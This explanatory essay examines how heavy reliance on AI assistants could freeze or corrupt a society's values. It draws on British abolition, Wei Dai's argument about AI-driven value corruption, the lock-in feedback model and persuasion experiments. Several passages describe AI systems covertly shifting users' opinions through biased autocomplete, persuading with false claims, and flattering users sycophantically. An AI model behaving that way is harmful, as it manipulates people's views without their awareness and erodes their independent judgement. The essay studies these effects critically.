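# Institutional safeguards for collective reflection in a society that relies on AI

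## What does it mean to protect collective reflection?

Collective reflection is how a society examines and revises its values through argument, experience and dissent. Nobody is in charge of it, and it often takes longer than a lifetime. The abolition of slavery in the British Empire is a good case to study because historians know a great deal about who argued what and when, and because almost everyone now agrees it was an improvement.

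For most of the eighteenth century, the Atlantic slave trade was an ordinary business in Britain. John Newton, who captained slave ships and later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", was deeply religious and had no scruples about his work. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which describes a lecture by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, he felt horror at what he had done only later in life, once an organised movement had called the trade into question, although he had had decades to reach that view alone.

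Dissent was much older than that movement. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown discussed how opposition to slavery spread over some 150 years. Yet a campaign formed only in the late 1780s. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says that, broadly, the American Revolution and its aftermath created the conditions for a small group to come together and try to persuade the British authorities to end the slave trade.

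Most of the founders of that group were Quakers, a religious minority that had already begun to live by the principle it was urging on others. By 1776 Quaker meetings on both sides of the Atlantic were expelling members who traded in slaves, and the Philadelphia meeting was expelling those who owned them. Philosophers call this an experiment in living, in which people act on a moral principle and see what happens. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that such experiments can improve moral principles, and that they correct systematic bias better when everyone affected helps design and interpret them. Her examples come from after emancipation, when Haiti, Jamaica and the United States each tried systems of free labour and the freed people contested the terms. Former slaveholders were poor judges of whether these systems amounted to freedom.

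Public argument spread the antislavery campaign beyond the Quakers. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how pamphlets, poems and sermons circulated widely, local chapters petitioned Parliament, and people of different classes and religions boycotted slave-grown sugar. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution then stopped the campaign for some years. It recovered because activists at home persisted and enslaved people in the colonies resisted.

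Britain moved toward abolition in steps. The Sentience Institute, a think tank that studied the case for lessons for the movement against animal farming, highlights *Somerset v. Stewart* in 1772 (the judgment that stopped a slaveholder from removing a man from England by force), the founding of the Abolition Committee in 1787, a turn to gradual abolition in 1792, the end of the slave trade in 1807 and the abolition of slavery in 1833. The 1833 Act still bound most of the freed people to their former owners as unpaid "apprentices", an arrangement that ended in 1838 after more campaigning. Parliament could revisit its own decision, see that it was bad, and change it.

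So the process had at least four parts: dissenters, separate groups that tried another way of living, public argument, and law that people could change again. One case cannot prove that every moral revision needs all four, but it does suggest how much can depend on circumstance. If Brown is right, the campaign might have formed much later without the American Revolution, and nothing guaranteed that the campaigners would win.

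### Safeguards, lock-in and irreversible decisions

A safeguard is a rule, institution or practice meant to protect collective reflection, whatever values that reflection leads to. The right to petition Parliament is an example. Abolitionists used it, and so did the merchants and planters who lived off slavery. The right affected the outcome without determining it, much as rules of evidence affect a court's verdicts.

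Safeguards are meant to prevent lock-in, a state in which a set of values or beliefs has become dominant and very hard to change. Some researchers fear this could happen if people and AI systems keep learning from each other's output. A view can be dominant without being locked in. Acceptance of slavery was dominant in Britain in 1750, for example, but a Quaker could still publish a tract against it and a court could still hear a case about it.

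An irreversible decision is one that later people could not undo, or could undo only with prohibitive difficulty. Most laws are reversible, but some of their effects are not. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to abolish the slave trade gradually, but the Lords did not agree, and the trade continued until 1807. In those fifteen years British ships carried hundreds of thousands more enslaved people across the Atlantic, and no later Parliament could undo that. Delay can therefore have irreversible effects too, so it is not always the cautious choice.

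Protecting a process of collective reflection is not neutral, partly because delay suits whoever is content with things as they are. The choice of participants also favors some people over others. Enslaved people had no vote and no seat in Parliament, so a rule that preserved the British debate as it stood would have kept them out of it. Anderson's condition, that the people whom an experiment affects should help to interpret it, is itself a judgment about who counts. The belief that a society ought to keep its values open to revision is also a value. A safeguard that keeps moral questions open imposes that value on any community that takes its morality to be revealed and final, and such a community has little reason to want it.

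The distinction between process and outcome is still useful. A rule that protects slavery's critics and its defenders alike is very different from a rule that declares one of them correct. The defensible claim is the modest one that people on several sides of a dispute could accept a good safeguard before they knew who would win, and that its designers should admit whom it burdens.

### How far people rely on AI in late 2026

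In an AI-saturated society, most people think, write and decide with the help of a few AI systems. The world of late 2026 is not there yet but is moving quickly in that direction. OpenAI's ChatGPT, the largest assistant, had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and more than 1.2 billion by the start of December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying a Bloomberg report. That is about one in seven people alive. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz reports in *OpenAI*, an interview with ChatGPT's consumer product lead Adam Fry, that the latest 200 million arrived within sixty days.

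Google's chief executive announced that the company's Gemini app has reached one billion users, according to AP's *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that these are monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier. A monthly count includes people who use an app too rarely to appear in a weekly one, and many people presumably appear in both companies' totals, so adding the totals would be wrong.

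Meta is harder to place. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta's apps, which include Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, average 3.64 billion daily users, and that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada have set up accounts for Muse, the personal AI agent Meta launched in August. Meta can put an assistant in front of those 3.64 billion people, but the figure does not measure how many of them use one.

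Headcounts also leave out what people do with these systems. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a broader range of tasks over time. Fry told Kantrowitz that users first came for help with writing and code, and now also look up people and places and ask about money and health. He put ChatGPT's search-like queries at about a fifth of Google's volume, but that figure warrants caution. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI has not explained the comparison, and cites an older outside estimate of about 12 percent.

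These figures don't include the number that would matter most here, which is how many users bring moral or political questions to an assistant. Still, a person who uses an assistant to look up facts and draft letters is using it for much of the work of forming an opinion. Two companies each now offer that help to a billion people or more, far more than any printer, preacher or newspaper could reach in Newton's Britain.

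### Two ways AI could corrupt human values

In 2018, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety and philosophy, described two problems. Both concern what happens after engineers have built "aligned" AI, meaning systems that try to do what their users want.

One danger is that AI systems may corrupt human values without anybody intending it. They could give people so much power, or put them in such strange situations, that their moral development cannot keep up. They could invent pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist, with a stronger pull than video games and social media already have on some people. An assistant that tries hard to find out what its user most wants may, in effect, be searching for whatever the user is worst at judging. It may also answer a user's moral question with an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai granted that new technology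 would cause some of this anyway, but he worried that AI would speed up the technology more than it sped up the understanding of how to handle it.

The other problem is deliberate corruption. When there are many AI systems with many owners, each owner has an incentive to use AI to shift other people's values in its own favour, even when those people lose more than the owner gains. Dai thought attack would be easier than defence. A manipulator has a clear goal and can check whether the target has accepted the view or started to behave profitably, but a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify that difference. Cutting off all outside contact would work, including contact with other humans, who might be passing on what an AI had told them, but it would also end one's own moral growth.

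He added that this contest favours the dogmatic, because somebody who is certain of a simple set of values can tell an AI to block every message that might change them, but somebody who is unsure and wants to go on learning cannot. Abolition depended on people who were unsure, or at least on people like Newton whom others could still reach.

Both problems can be understood by analogy with machine learning. An image classifier can perform well on pictures like those it learned from and fail badly on others. Distributional shift occurs when the inputs come to differ from the training data. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the system gets it wrong. Dai suggested that human values have the same weakness, in that they make sense in a small range of familiar situations but may give nearly random answers outside it.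 Suppose a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. Few people have intuitions they would defend about whether its owner may switch it off, whether it helps to save the game first if nobody will ever resume it, or whether it matters that identical creatures are living in another copy.

An AI safety researcher who answered him found the analogy weaker than it looks. Humans' quick intuitions might well go badly wrong in a new environment, but humans can also reason explicitly and notice when they don't understand a situation. Explicit reasoning has generalised well to conditions far from those in which humans evolved, whereas today's machine-learning systems can fail on inputs very close to their training data.

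Dai accepted part of this. He thought explicit reasoning might eventually arrive at correct judgements, given enough time and friendly people to talk to, though perhaps only for a small fraction of people. In the short run it is often wrong. Intuition and reasoning can check each other. For example, another participant argued that when a grand theory of society recommends killing a whole class of people, the gut feeling against it is the safer guide. But both can err in the same direction, as they do when people reason towards what they already want. Dai cited Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases of humans defeating this check in other humans, and he doubted that it would hold against a much more capable persuader.

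The reply about explicit reasoning is right about the record, but the reasoning that eventually worked was done over generations by many people who disagreed. The ability to reason was not enough by itself, since Newton and the planters' pamphleteers had it too. The record is therefore good evidence for collective reflection, but much weaker evidence for the reflection of one person alone with a very persuasive assistant. If AI shortened the process or reduced the disagreement, the past success of human reasoning would be weaker evidence that it will succeed in the future.

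Another commenter asked how a person's values could be wrong if those values are the standard of right and wrong. Dai had no formal answer, but he pointed out that some values seem less arbitrary than others, and that one with a deep philosophical justification has a better claim than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting someone's brain. A safeguard can work without a full theory of this, because its designers need to recognise bad ways of changing minds, such as deception, rather than list the correct values.

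People can come to recognise failures in their values that they once could not see. Newton failed to see his error for decades, then saw it with help from people who had never shared it. It is therefore a false dilemma to say that either people cannot recognise the cases in which their values fail, and nothing can be done, or they can, and are already safe.

Institutions can provide that kind of help. A researcher who broadly agreed with Dai, but thought it more urgent to build AI that does what its users intend, suggested measures including changes to the institutions and default settings under which people's values develop. Proposals of this sort fall into four groups. The first would keep many independent communities, whose members form their views without drawing mainly on the same sources as other groups, so that people who don't share an error can point it out. The second would slow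 irreversible decisions to allow more time for argument. These proposals range from waiting periods for single measures to the long reflection, in which humanity would work out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps, and viatopia, the philosopher William MacAskill's name for a state from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future. The third would limit the influence of any single AI provider, meaning a company or public body that trains or operates AI systems for large numbers of people, to reduce the harm if one provider makes a mistake or a manipulator takes control of it. The fourth would keep places for unassisted deliberation, where people discuss and judge without using AI, so that they can practise reasoning for themselves and compare the results with what they conclude when an assistant helps.

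## Could shared reliance on AI freeze a society's values?

Wei Dai feared that strange new circumstances, or somebody with a motive, could corrupt human values. A society's values might also stop changing simply because people and an AI system keep repeating one another's opinions.

Suppose a hundred people ask the same AI assistant whether it is wrong to eat octopus. The company trained the assistant on text that people wrote and on people's ratings of its answers, so it leans towards what most of them already think. Users without a firm view defer to it a little. Some months later, the company trains a new version on more recent text and ratings, which include the opinions that the old version shifted. Because the training counts these opinions as new evidence, the new version leans further the same way and sounds more confident. Users mistake it for an independent source and shift again,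 until nearly all of them are confident in the same view without having learned anything new about octopuses.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that such a loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs, and that contrary evidence will then barely change those beliefs. They support this with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations with ChatGPT. The argument depends mainly on the mathematical model, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

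### A loop of trust

The model has N agents, namely one AI system and N − 1 users. All of them try to estimate an unknown number, μ, which stands for the right answer to some question and never changes. At every step each agent takes a measurement of μ with some random error. The average of an agent's own measurements, μ̂, is its private belief. Ten measurements justify ten times the confidence of one, so confidence in the private belief grows at a steady rate. (Confidence here means what statisticians call precision, which is one divided by the variance.)

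Each agent also has an aggregate belief, ν̂, which is its opinion all things considered. To form it, the agent averages its private belief with the aggregate beliefs of those it trusts, giving more weight to the more confident ones. Confidence then adds up:

q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W q(t)

Here p lists the agents' private confidence and q lists their aggregate confidence. In the trust matrix W, the entry in row i and column j is how much agent i trusts agent j. If the entry is 0, i ignores j; if it is 0.1, i counts j's stated confidence at a tenth of its value; if it is 1, i accepts it in full. The AI trusts each user to degree λ₁, which represents how strongly its training follows users' preferences, and each user trusts the AI to degree λ₂. Users do not talk to each other, so all other entries are 0.

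Adding confidence in this way would be correct if the sources were independent, but here they aren't. The AI's belief already includes what the user told it earlier, so the user counts that part twice. The AI then learns the double-counted version and passes it on to all users, who each count it again.

Whether this feedback fades or grows depends on how much of each unit of the AI's confidence returns to it after one trip around the loop. Each user adds λ₂ of that unit to their own confidence, and the AI then takes back λ₁ of what each of the N − 1 users added, so (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ returns. If this amount is below 1, the feedback shrinks with each trip. If it is above 1, the feedback grows exponentially, while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's beliefs converge on the truth with probability one when the amount is at or below 1, and with probability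 zero when it is above 1.

### A hundred users

With 100 users and trust of 0.1 each way, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is the threshold. These people eventually find the truth, but they are much too confident along the way. Each echo stays the same strength, so the echoes pile up, and the confidence people claim grows with the square of time while their evidence grows only linearly.

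If both degrees of trust rise to 0.11, the product is 1.21. One unit of confidence then grows to 6.7 after ten trips round the loop and to nearly 14,000 after fifty. New measurements keep arriving, but they soon make up too small a share of anyone's total confidence to matter. The earliest measurements count the most because they have gone round the loop the most times. A measurement from the fiftieth step has less than a hundredth of the weight of one from the first.

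The theorem makes sense only if the belief that gets stuck is the aggregate belief, ν̂, which the proof in the appendix uses to define the error. The main text states the theorem for the private belief, μ̂, but that cannot be right, because an average of more and more independent, unbiased measurements approaches the truth whatever anybody else thinks. On the corrected reading, people in this model still gather more good evidence of their own every day, but what they hear from the AI outweighs it. Someone who looked only at their own measurements would get the right answer.

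"False" is also a weak claim here, because the theorem proves only that the belief is not exactly right. For 100 users with trust of 0.11, the model's equations imply that the final belief's error is typically about 3 percent of a single measurement's error. That is as accurate as averaging more than a thousand independent measurements, so a society that froze there would have little reason for concern. The error grows as trust rises, because the outcome then depends on fewer early steps.

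Freezing a society's values would also be worse if early evidence were poorer than later evidence. In the model, a measurement on the first day is as good as one on the last, but moral learning does not seem to work like that. The freed people of Haiti and Jamaica contested systems of free labour that no one in Britain had seen tried by 1750. A society that had settled its opinion on the evidence available in 1750 could not have used what they knew.

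The threshold for lock-in looks very low for systems of the present size. If a billion people used one assistant, trust of about 0.00003 in each direction would be enough. But this assumes that the AI's trust in each user stays the same however many users there are. Qiu and colleagues note in a footnote that it may not, because people trust each member of a group less as the group grows. A poll of five million strangers may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI instead divides a fixed total weight of 1 among its users, N cancels out, the product is λ₂, and lock-in occurs only if users trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Whether a billion users make the loop stronger than a thousand do would therefore depend on how companies weight what they learn from users, which is an assumption of the model.

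Finally, in the model, lock-in lasts only as long as the trust does. If both degrees of trust fell from 0.11 to 0.09, the product would drop to 0.81, and people's own measurements would slowly outweigh the old echoes. That would take roughly as long as the false confidence had taken to build up. Qiu and colleagues extend their theorem to trust that changes over time, but only where it changes slowly and stays above the threshold. The theorem therefore describes a state that people could leave but have no reason to leave while they trust the AI. They may well go on trusting it, since everyone they could compare notes with agrees with it.

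### A simulated society

Qiu and colleagues also ran the loop in words, because numbers represent opinions poorly. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play 100 people and had another copy play an authority. The people believed the authority was an expert, but it knew only what they themselves believed. The four topics came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue them out of an opinion. One was whether population decline is good for future young people, and another was whether history should judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg a failure by her own ideals for not leaving the US Supreme Court after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and updated their views, and a larger model rated every view on a scale from 0 to 1.

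The group converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9, on all four topics. In the Ginsburg run, opinions started divided, averaging near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost everybody was near 0.9. The pattern held across eight runs.

The instructions probably explain much of this. They described the authority as having expertise and the simulated people as keen to update their beliefs. The simulated people had to take an unambiguous stance and could not call the issue complex. The authority had to choose one of the existing beliefs rather than describe the range of them. If an authority can repeat only one opinion at a time, and everyone moves towards it, minority opinions will tend to disappear by chance alone. Banning hedged answers also makes it harder for the group to settle in the middle.

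The simulation shows convergence more clearly than lock-in. A test of lock-in would give the group good contrary evidence after it had converged and check whether its views changed. Qiu and colleagues say they would like to study new evidence next. It is also unclear how much chatbots playing people can reveal about people. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), a similar simulation with a different family of models, explicitly warns that its results are not evidence about human behaviour and should not support policy claims. The same caution seems right for Qiu and colleagues' simulation.

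### Real conversations

The third part of the study uses WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT held through a free website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues started with 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users and removed 97,809 that looked automated. They used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation, arranged some 5.4 million concepts in a tree with related ones on nearby branches, and picked out the 2.5 percent most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is the distance in the tree between two concepts chosen at random from users' messages. A score of 1 means the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means they are identical.

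Qiu and colleagues reasoned that if the loop is real, diversity should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward whenever OpenAI replaced a model with a version trained on newer human data. Results for the first prediction were mixed. Among value-laden concepts, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both models. As people used the chatbots more, diversity rose among light users but fell among heavy ones. The researchers suggest that new users find more things to do with a chatbot as they go, and that those who find it less useful drop out.

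The second prediction was better supported. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes that could be tested, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some alternative measures gave ambiguous results for the last change, and one showed an upward turn.

Qiu and colleagues also compared the same heavy users before and after version changes, because a trend in a crowd can come from a change in who is in it. They controlled for time, language and other factors. All six measures fell with each change, but only two fell significantly (p = 0.035 and 0.030), and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for six tests. Those two fell by about 0.1 on their own scales, or around a seventh of a standard deviation of the variation that the regression left unexplained. The main measure fell by slightly less in these terms and narrowly missed significance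 (p = 0.07). Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and write that they aren't certain why the drops occur.

In an abstract for a workshop version of the study, Qiu and colleagues write that observations of diversity loss in ChatGPT usage data prompted the work. If those observations came from WildChat, the team tested its hypothesis on the same data that suggested it, which is another reason to treat the findings with care.

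The users were not typical either. Qiu and colleagues describe WildChat as free of self-selection bias, but *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) explains that its users opted in on Hugging Face, a website popular mainly with AI developers. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat greatly over-represents skilled "power" users. Their Copilot data also support another explanation for trends of this kind, which is that new users differ from earlier ones. This accounted for most of the considerable change in Copilot users as a group over six months, while individuals changed very little. Comparing heavy WildChat users with themselves over time does guard against this problem, but the main measure in that comparison is based on only 181 people, from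 the most active 1 percent.

The biggest difficulty, though, is that the study measures which subjects users mention rather than what they think about them. Someone who asks ChatGPT for arguments against abortion and someone who asks for arguments in favour count as alike, because both mention abortion. If everyone began arguing about the same moral question, measured diversity would fall sharply even if they disagreed about it more than ever. British newspapers would presumably have shown a similar drop in 1788, when the slave trade became the main subject of public debate. The WildChat results may show that users' subjects narrowed, but they provide little evidence about whether users' values did.

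### What if people talk to each other?

Users in the model never speak to one another. If they did, their conversations would strengthen the loop, because friends who trust one another also double-count one another's opinions, and every additional link adds to the effect. Even without the AI, 101 people who listen to each other cross the threshold as soon as each trusts each of the others by more than 0.01.

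By that standard, almost any village should have locked itself into false beliefs long before computers existed, yet Britain abolished slavery. This looks like a serious problem for the theory. Something in real societies must weaken the feedback. One possible explanation is that people sometimes discount shared sources. A person who hears the same rumour from three neighbours may ask where each of them heard it. Another is that people die, and their children don't fully inherit their confidence. New evidence can also be of a different kind, rather than another noisy measurement of the same quantity, as it was when freed people described what apprenticeship was like.

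A defender of the hypothesis could reply that acceptance of slavery lasted for thousands of years, and that one source consulted by a billion people is much harder to discount than a neighbour. People can ask a neighbour where a rumour came from, but they can't easily find out how much of an assistant's opinion comes from people who had already consulted it. Qiu and colleagues argue that users see AI systems as objective third parties and may not consider how the systems learn. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how much users discount what the systems tell them, and the threshold depends on that amount.

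*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models the same loop with people who do talk to one another. Each person starts with one piece of evidence, then repeatedly averages their opinion with those of the people they listen to. An AI system trains on everyone's current opinions and feeds a summary back to them. Opinions converge with or without the AI, so convergence alone does not show that AI has done harm. A more useful measure is the distance between the final consensus and the one people would reach if everyone's evidence counted equally.

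If an AI system retrains too quickly, practically no way of weighting its training data improves the consensus across the range of societies modelled, because the system mostly learns from opinions it has just influenced. If it retrains slowly enough, some weightings do improve the consensus. Feedback between people and AI can therefore help people learn as well as mislead them. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of human thinking, data quality and AI capability. In that model, people and AI can improve each other, reach a fragile balance, or both decline towards uniformity. Greater reliance on AI can push them into that decline.

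Experiments on creative work also give mixed results. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes earlier findings that AI can improve each person's work while making different people's work more alike. It finds that more varied AI agents and closer interaction help preserve variety. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) describes chains in which participants rewrite a story in turn. AI-only chains produced the most varied stories at first but then converged, and mixed networks of humans and AI ended up with more varied stories. The paper also notes that human cultures converge even without AI, as people focus on refining what already works.

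### Values without a measurable truth

All of this assumes that there is a fact to get right. Qiu and colleagues mean their hypothesis to cover values too, and they give slavery and racism as examples of harmful beliefs a population might converge on. But their theorem requires a true value, μ, and nobody can measure the wrongness of slavery with a known margin of error. Philosophers also disagree about whether moral facts exist.

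Double-counting is still a problem for values. Whether people base a moral view on experience, argument or a reaction to a particular case, they should not become more confident in it because an AI has repeated their own opinion back to them. A society can detect this without knowing which view is correct. AI also seems to influence users' values, since *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgement that lasted 14 days. Without a truth to compare the resulting consensus with, critics cannot call it false, but they can object that people hold it more firmly than their reasons support and that it gives too much weight to the opinions that happened to come first.

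Writing style is a useful comparison because no one thinks there is a true style. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who use the same language model. If all of them adapt to the norm it sets, diversity decays exponentially. If each writer also has a personal target, diversity settles at a level above zero, but that level approaches zero as the pressure to conform increases. If values behave the same way, a shared assistant need not make everyone agree. Much would depend on whether people have commitments of their own, as the Quakers had, that they don't try to bring into line with the assistant, and on whether employers, schools or platforms penalise them for keeping those commitments.

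The model of Acemoglu and colleagues can also be applied to values. Its consensus is a weighted average of people's initial opinions, so even when a question has no correct answer, one can ask whose opinions got the most weight. Suppose a majority group is twice as large as a minority. An equal say for each person would give the majority two-thirds of the weight in the AI's training data. If the majority has more than 80 percent, the AI moves the consensus further from an equal say than it would be without AI, and this harm grows the more each group keeps to itself. Giving the minority extra weight helps only when the separation between the groups is moderate. An equal say is a political standard rather than a scientific one, though, and somebody has to decide who is in the population. In Britain in 1788, for example, whether the average included enslaved people would have mattered far more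 than any training schedule.

A society's values can also change without anyone changing their opinion. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people who delegate to an AI that refuses to act selfishly on their behalf. Because others can rely on that refusal, people who cooperate only with cooperators start cooperating. But selfish people gain more from the arrangement, so over time they become more common and cooperators become rarer, until people stop using the moral AI. If people can refuse to deal with one another, cooperation can last, though outcomes that favour the selfish remain possible. People in this model never double-count anything, so a society that had completely fixed its feedback loop could still lose the values it began with.

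## What do experiments show about AI's effect on opinion?

The models of lock-in assume that people's opinions move some way towards what an AI system tells them. The models' results depend heavily on the size of this shift, which experiments can measure. Researchers have also tested whether people who use the same system end up writing or thinking more alike, and in a few cases they have checked weeks or months later how much of a change remained.

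### Writing with an opinionated assistant

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write replies on a mock discussion page about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media in one group and against it in another.

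Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. People's reported views moved less. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of the group with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The two assistants shifted survey answers by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small.

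Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without taking any suggestion, and those who spent four to six minutes on a post still leaned towards the assistant's side, so they were not just accepting text to finish sooner. Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Even among those whose view it contradicted, only 30 percent thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

Jakesch and colleagues designed their experiment to find an effect if there was one, giving the assistant a strong bias and choosing a topic on which few people have entrenched views. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which uses a similar assistant, calls such a tool an "analytic extreme", but adds that supposedly neutral models also have systematic political and moral leanings. An ordinary assistant might well have a smaller effect. Jakesch and colleagues also did not measure participants' opinions before they started writing.

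*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others ran with 2,582 people. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in education while an AI assistant suggested phrases that favoured testing. On a five-point scale, their views ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested position than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Views shifted even among the about 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested words.

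In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, while those of people without an assistant did not. Some participants were warned about the bias before they wrote and others had it explained afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* also found that disclosure did not help, in a test of messages about four policies, including drug importation and geoengineering.

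AI can also influence people who only read its output. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results with or without an AI summary. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its stance. A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than one halfway down.

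### Arguing with a chatbot

An AI has more ways to persuade someone in a conversation than by suggesting a phrase. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a fixed position. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model wrote. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a percentage point on average. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, and moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale.

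Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

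Relative to that group, members of the public recruited online moved their partners by 4.7 points. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm moved theirs by 6.9 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human.

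The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had been coached on how it had beaten them. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across conditions the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely. Whether the claims were true made little difference. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

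AI may therefore influence opinion in two ways. The chatbots appear to persuade mostly by giving people reasons, good or bad, which they can in principle check and answer. The writing assistants had some effect beyond the arguments they supplied, since a list of the same arguments changed opinions less, and most users did not notice the influence. It is harder for people to argue with a sentence they half believe they wrote than with a reason a chatbot gives them.

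None of these figures directly measures the degree of trust that appears in Qiu and colleagues' model. The closest measurement may be in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed 33 percent of their answers when the AI disagreed and 0.3 percent when it agreed. That is a lot of deference, but people have little stake in a quick judgement about faces, and may hold on harder to a view about capital punishment. The participants also could not ask the AI for its reasons.

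### What remains after months

Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions only in the session in which participants used the writing assistant, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not follow participants over the long term. Neither study therefore shows whether a writing assistant's influence on opinion lasts.

More is known about how long the effects of conversations last. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. In the comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them re-rated the proposals five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The follow-up was not preregistered, but people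 who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human.

The team also tested whether the conversations changed behavior. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

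A single conversation therefore seems to have a small lasting effect, perhaps a seventh of its initial effect. But people talk to assistants repeatedly. If the lasting effects simply added up, ten conversations on one issue would shift opinion by 19 points. They might instead overlap, so that the tenth conversation only restores what had faded since the ninth. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future work. For a society that consults AI daily, it matters more than the size of the first effect.

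### Why the direction matters

Two points out of a hundred sounds negligible. Whether it is depends on whether everybody moves the same way.

Suppose a billion people rate their support for a proposal from 0 to 100. The ratings form a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, and anyone above 50 would vote in favour, so the vote is tied. Then suppose they all use an assistant that raises each person's rating by 2 points. About 32 million people who were just below 50 would now vote in favour, and the proposal would win by 53.2 percent to 46.8.

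Suppose instead that the assistant moves each person by 2 points in a random direction. About 32 million people again change sides, but 16 million go each way, so the vote is still tied. The assistant has influenced individuals as much as before without changing the society's decision. A billion independent shifts of this size would move the average by less than a ten-thousandth of a point.

Shifts in opinion can also depend on where people start. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a finding that sycophantic chatbots, which flatter their users, endorse users' beliefs and opinions almost 50 percent more than other people do. Such an assistant would make supporters more supportive and opponents more opposed. If it moved everyone 2 points further from the middle, the two groups would be 4 points further apart. But nobody would change sides and the average would stay at 50, so an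 experiment that reported only the average would show no effect.

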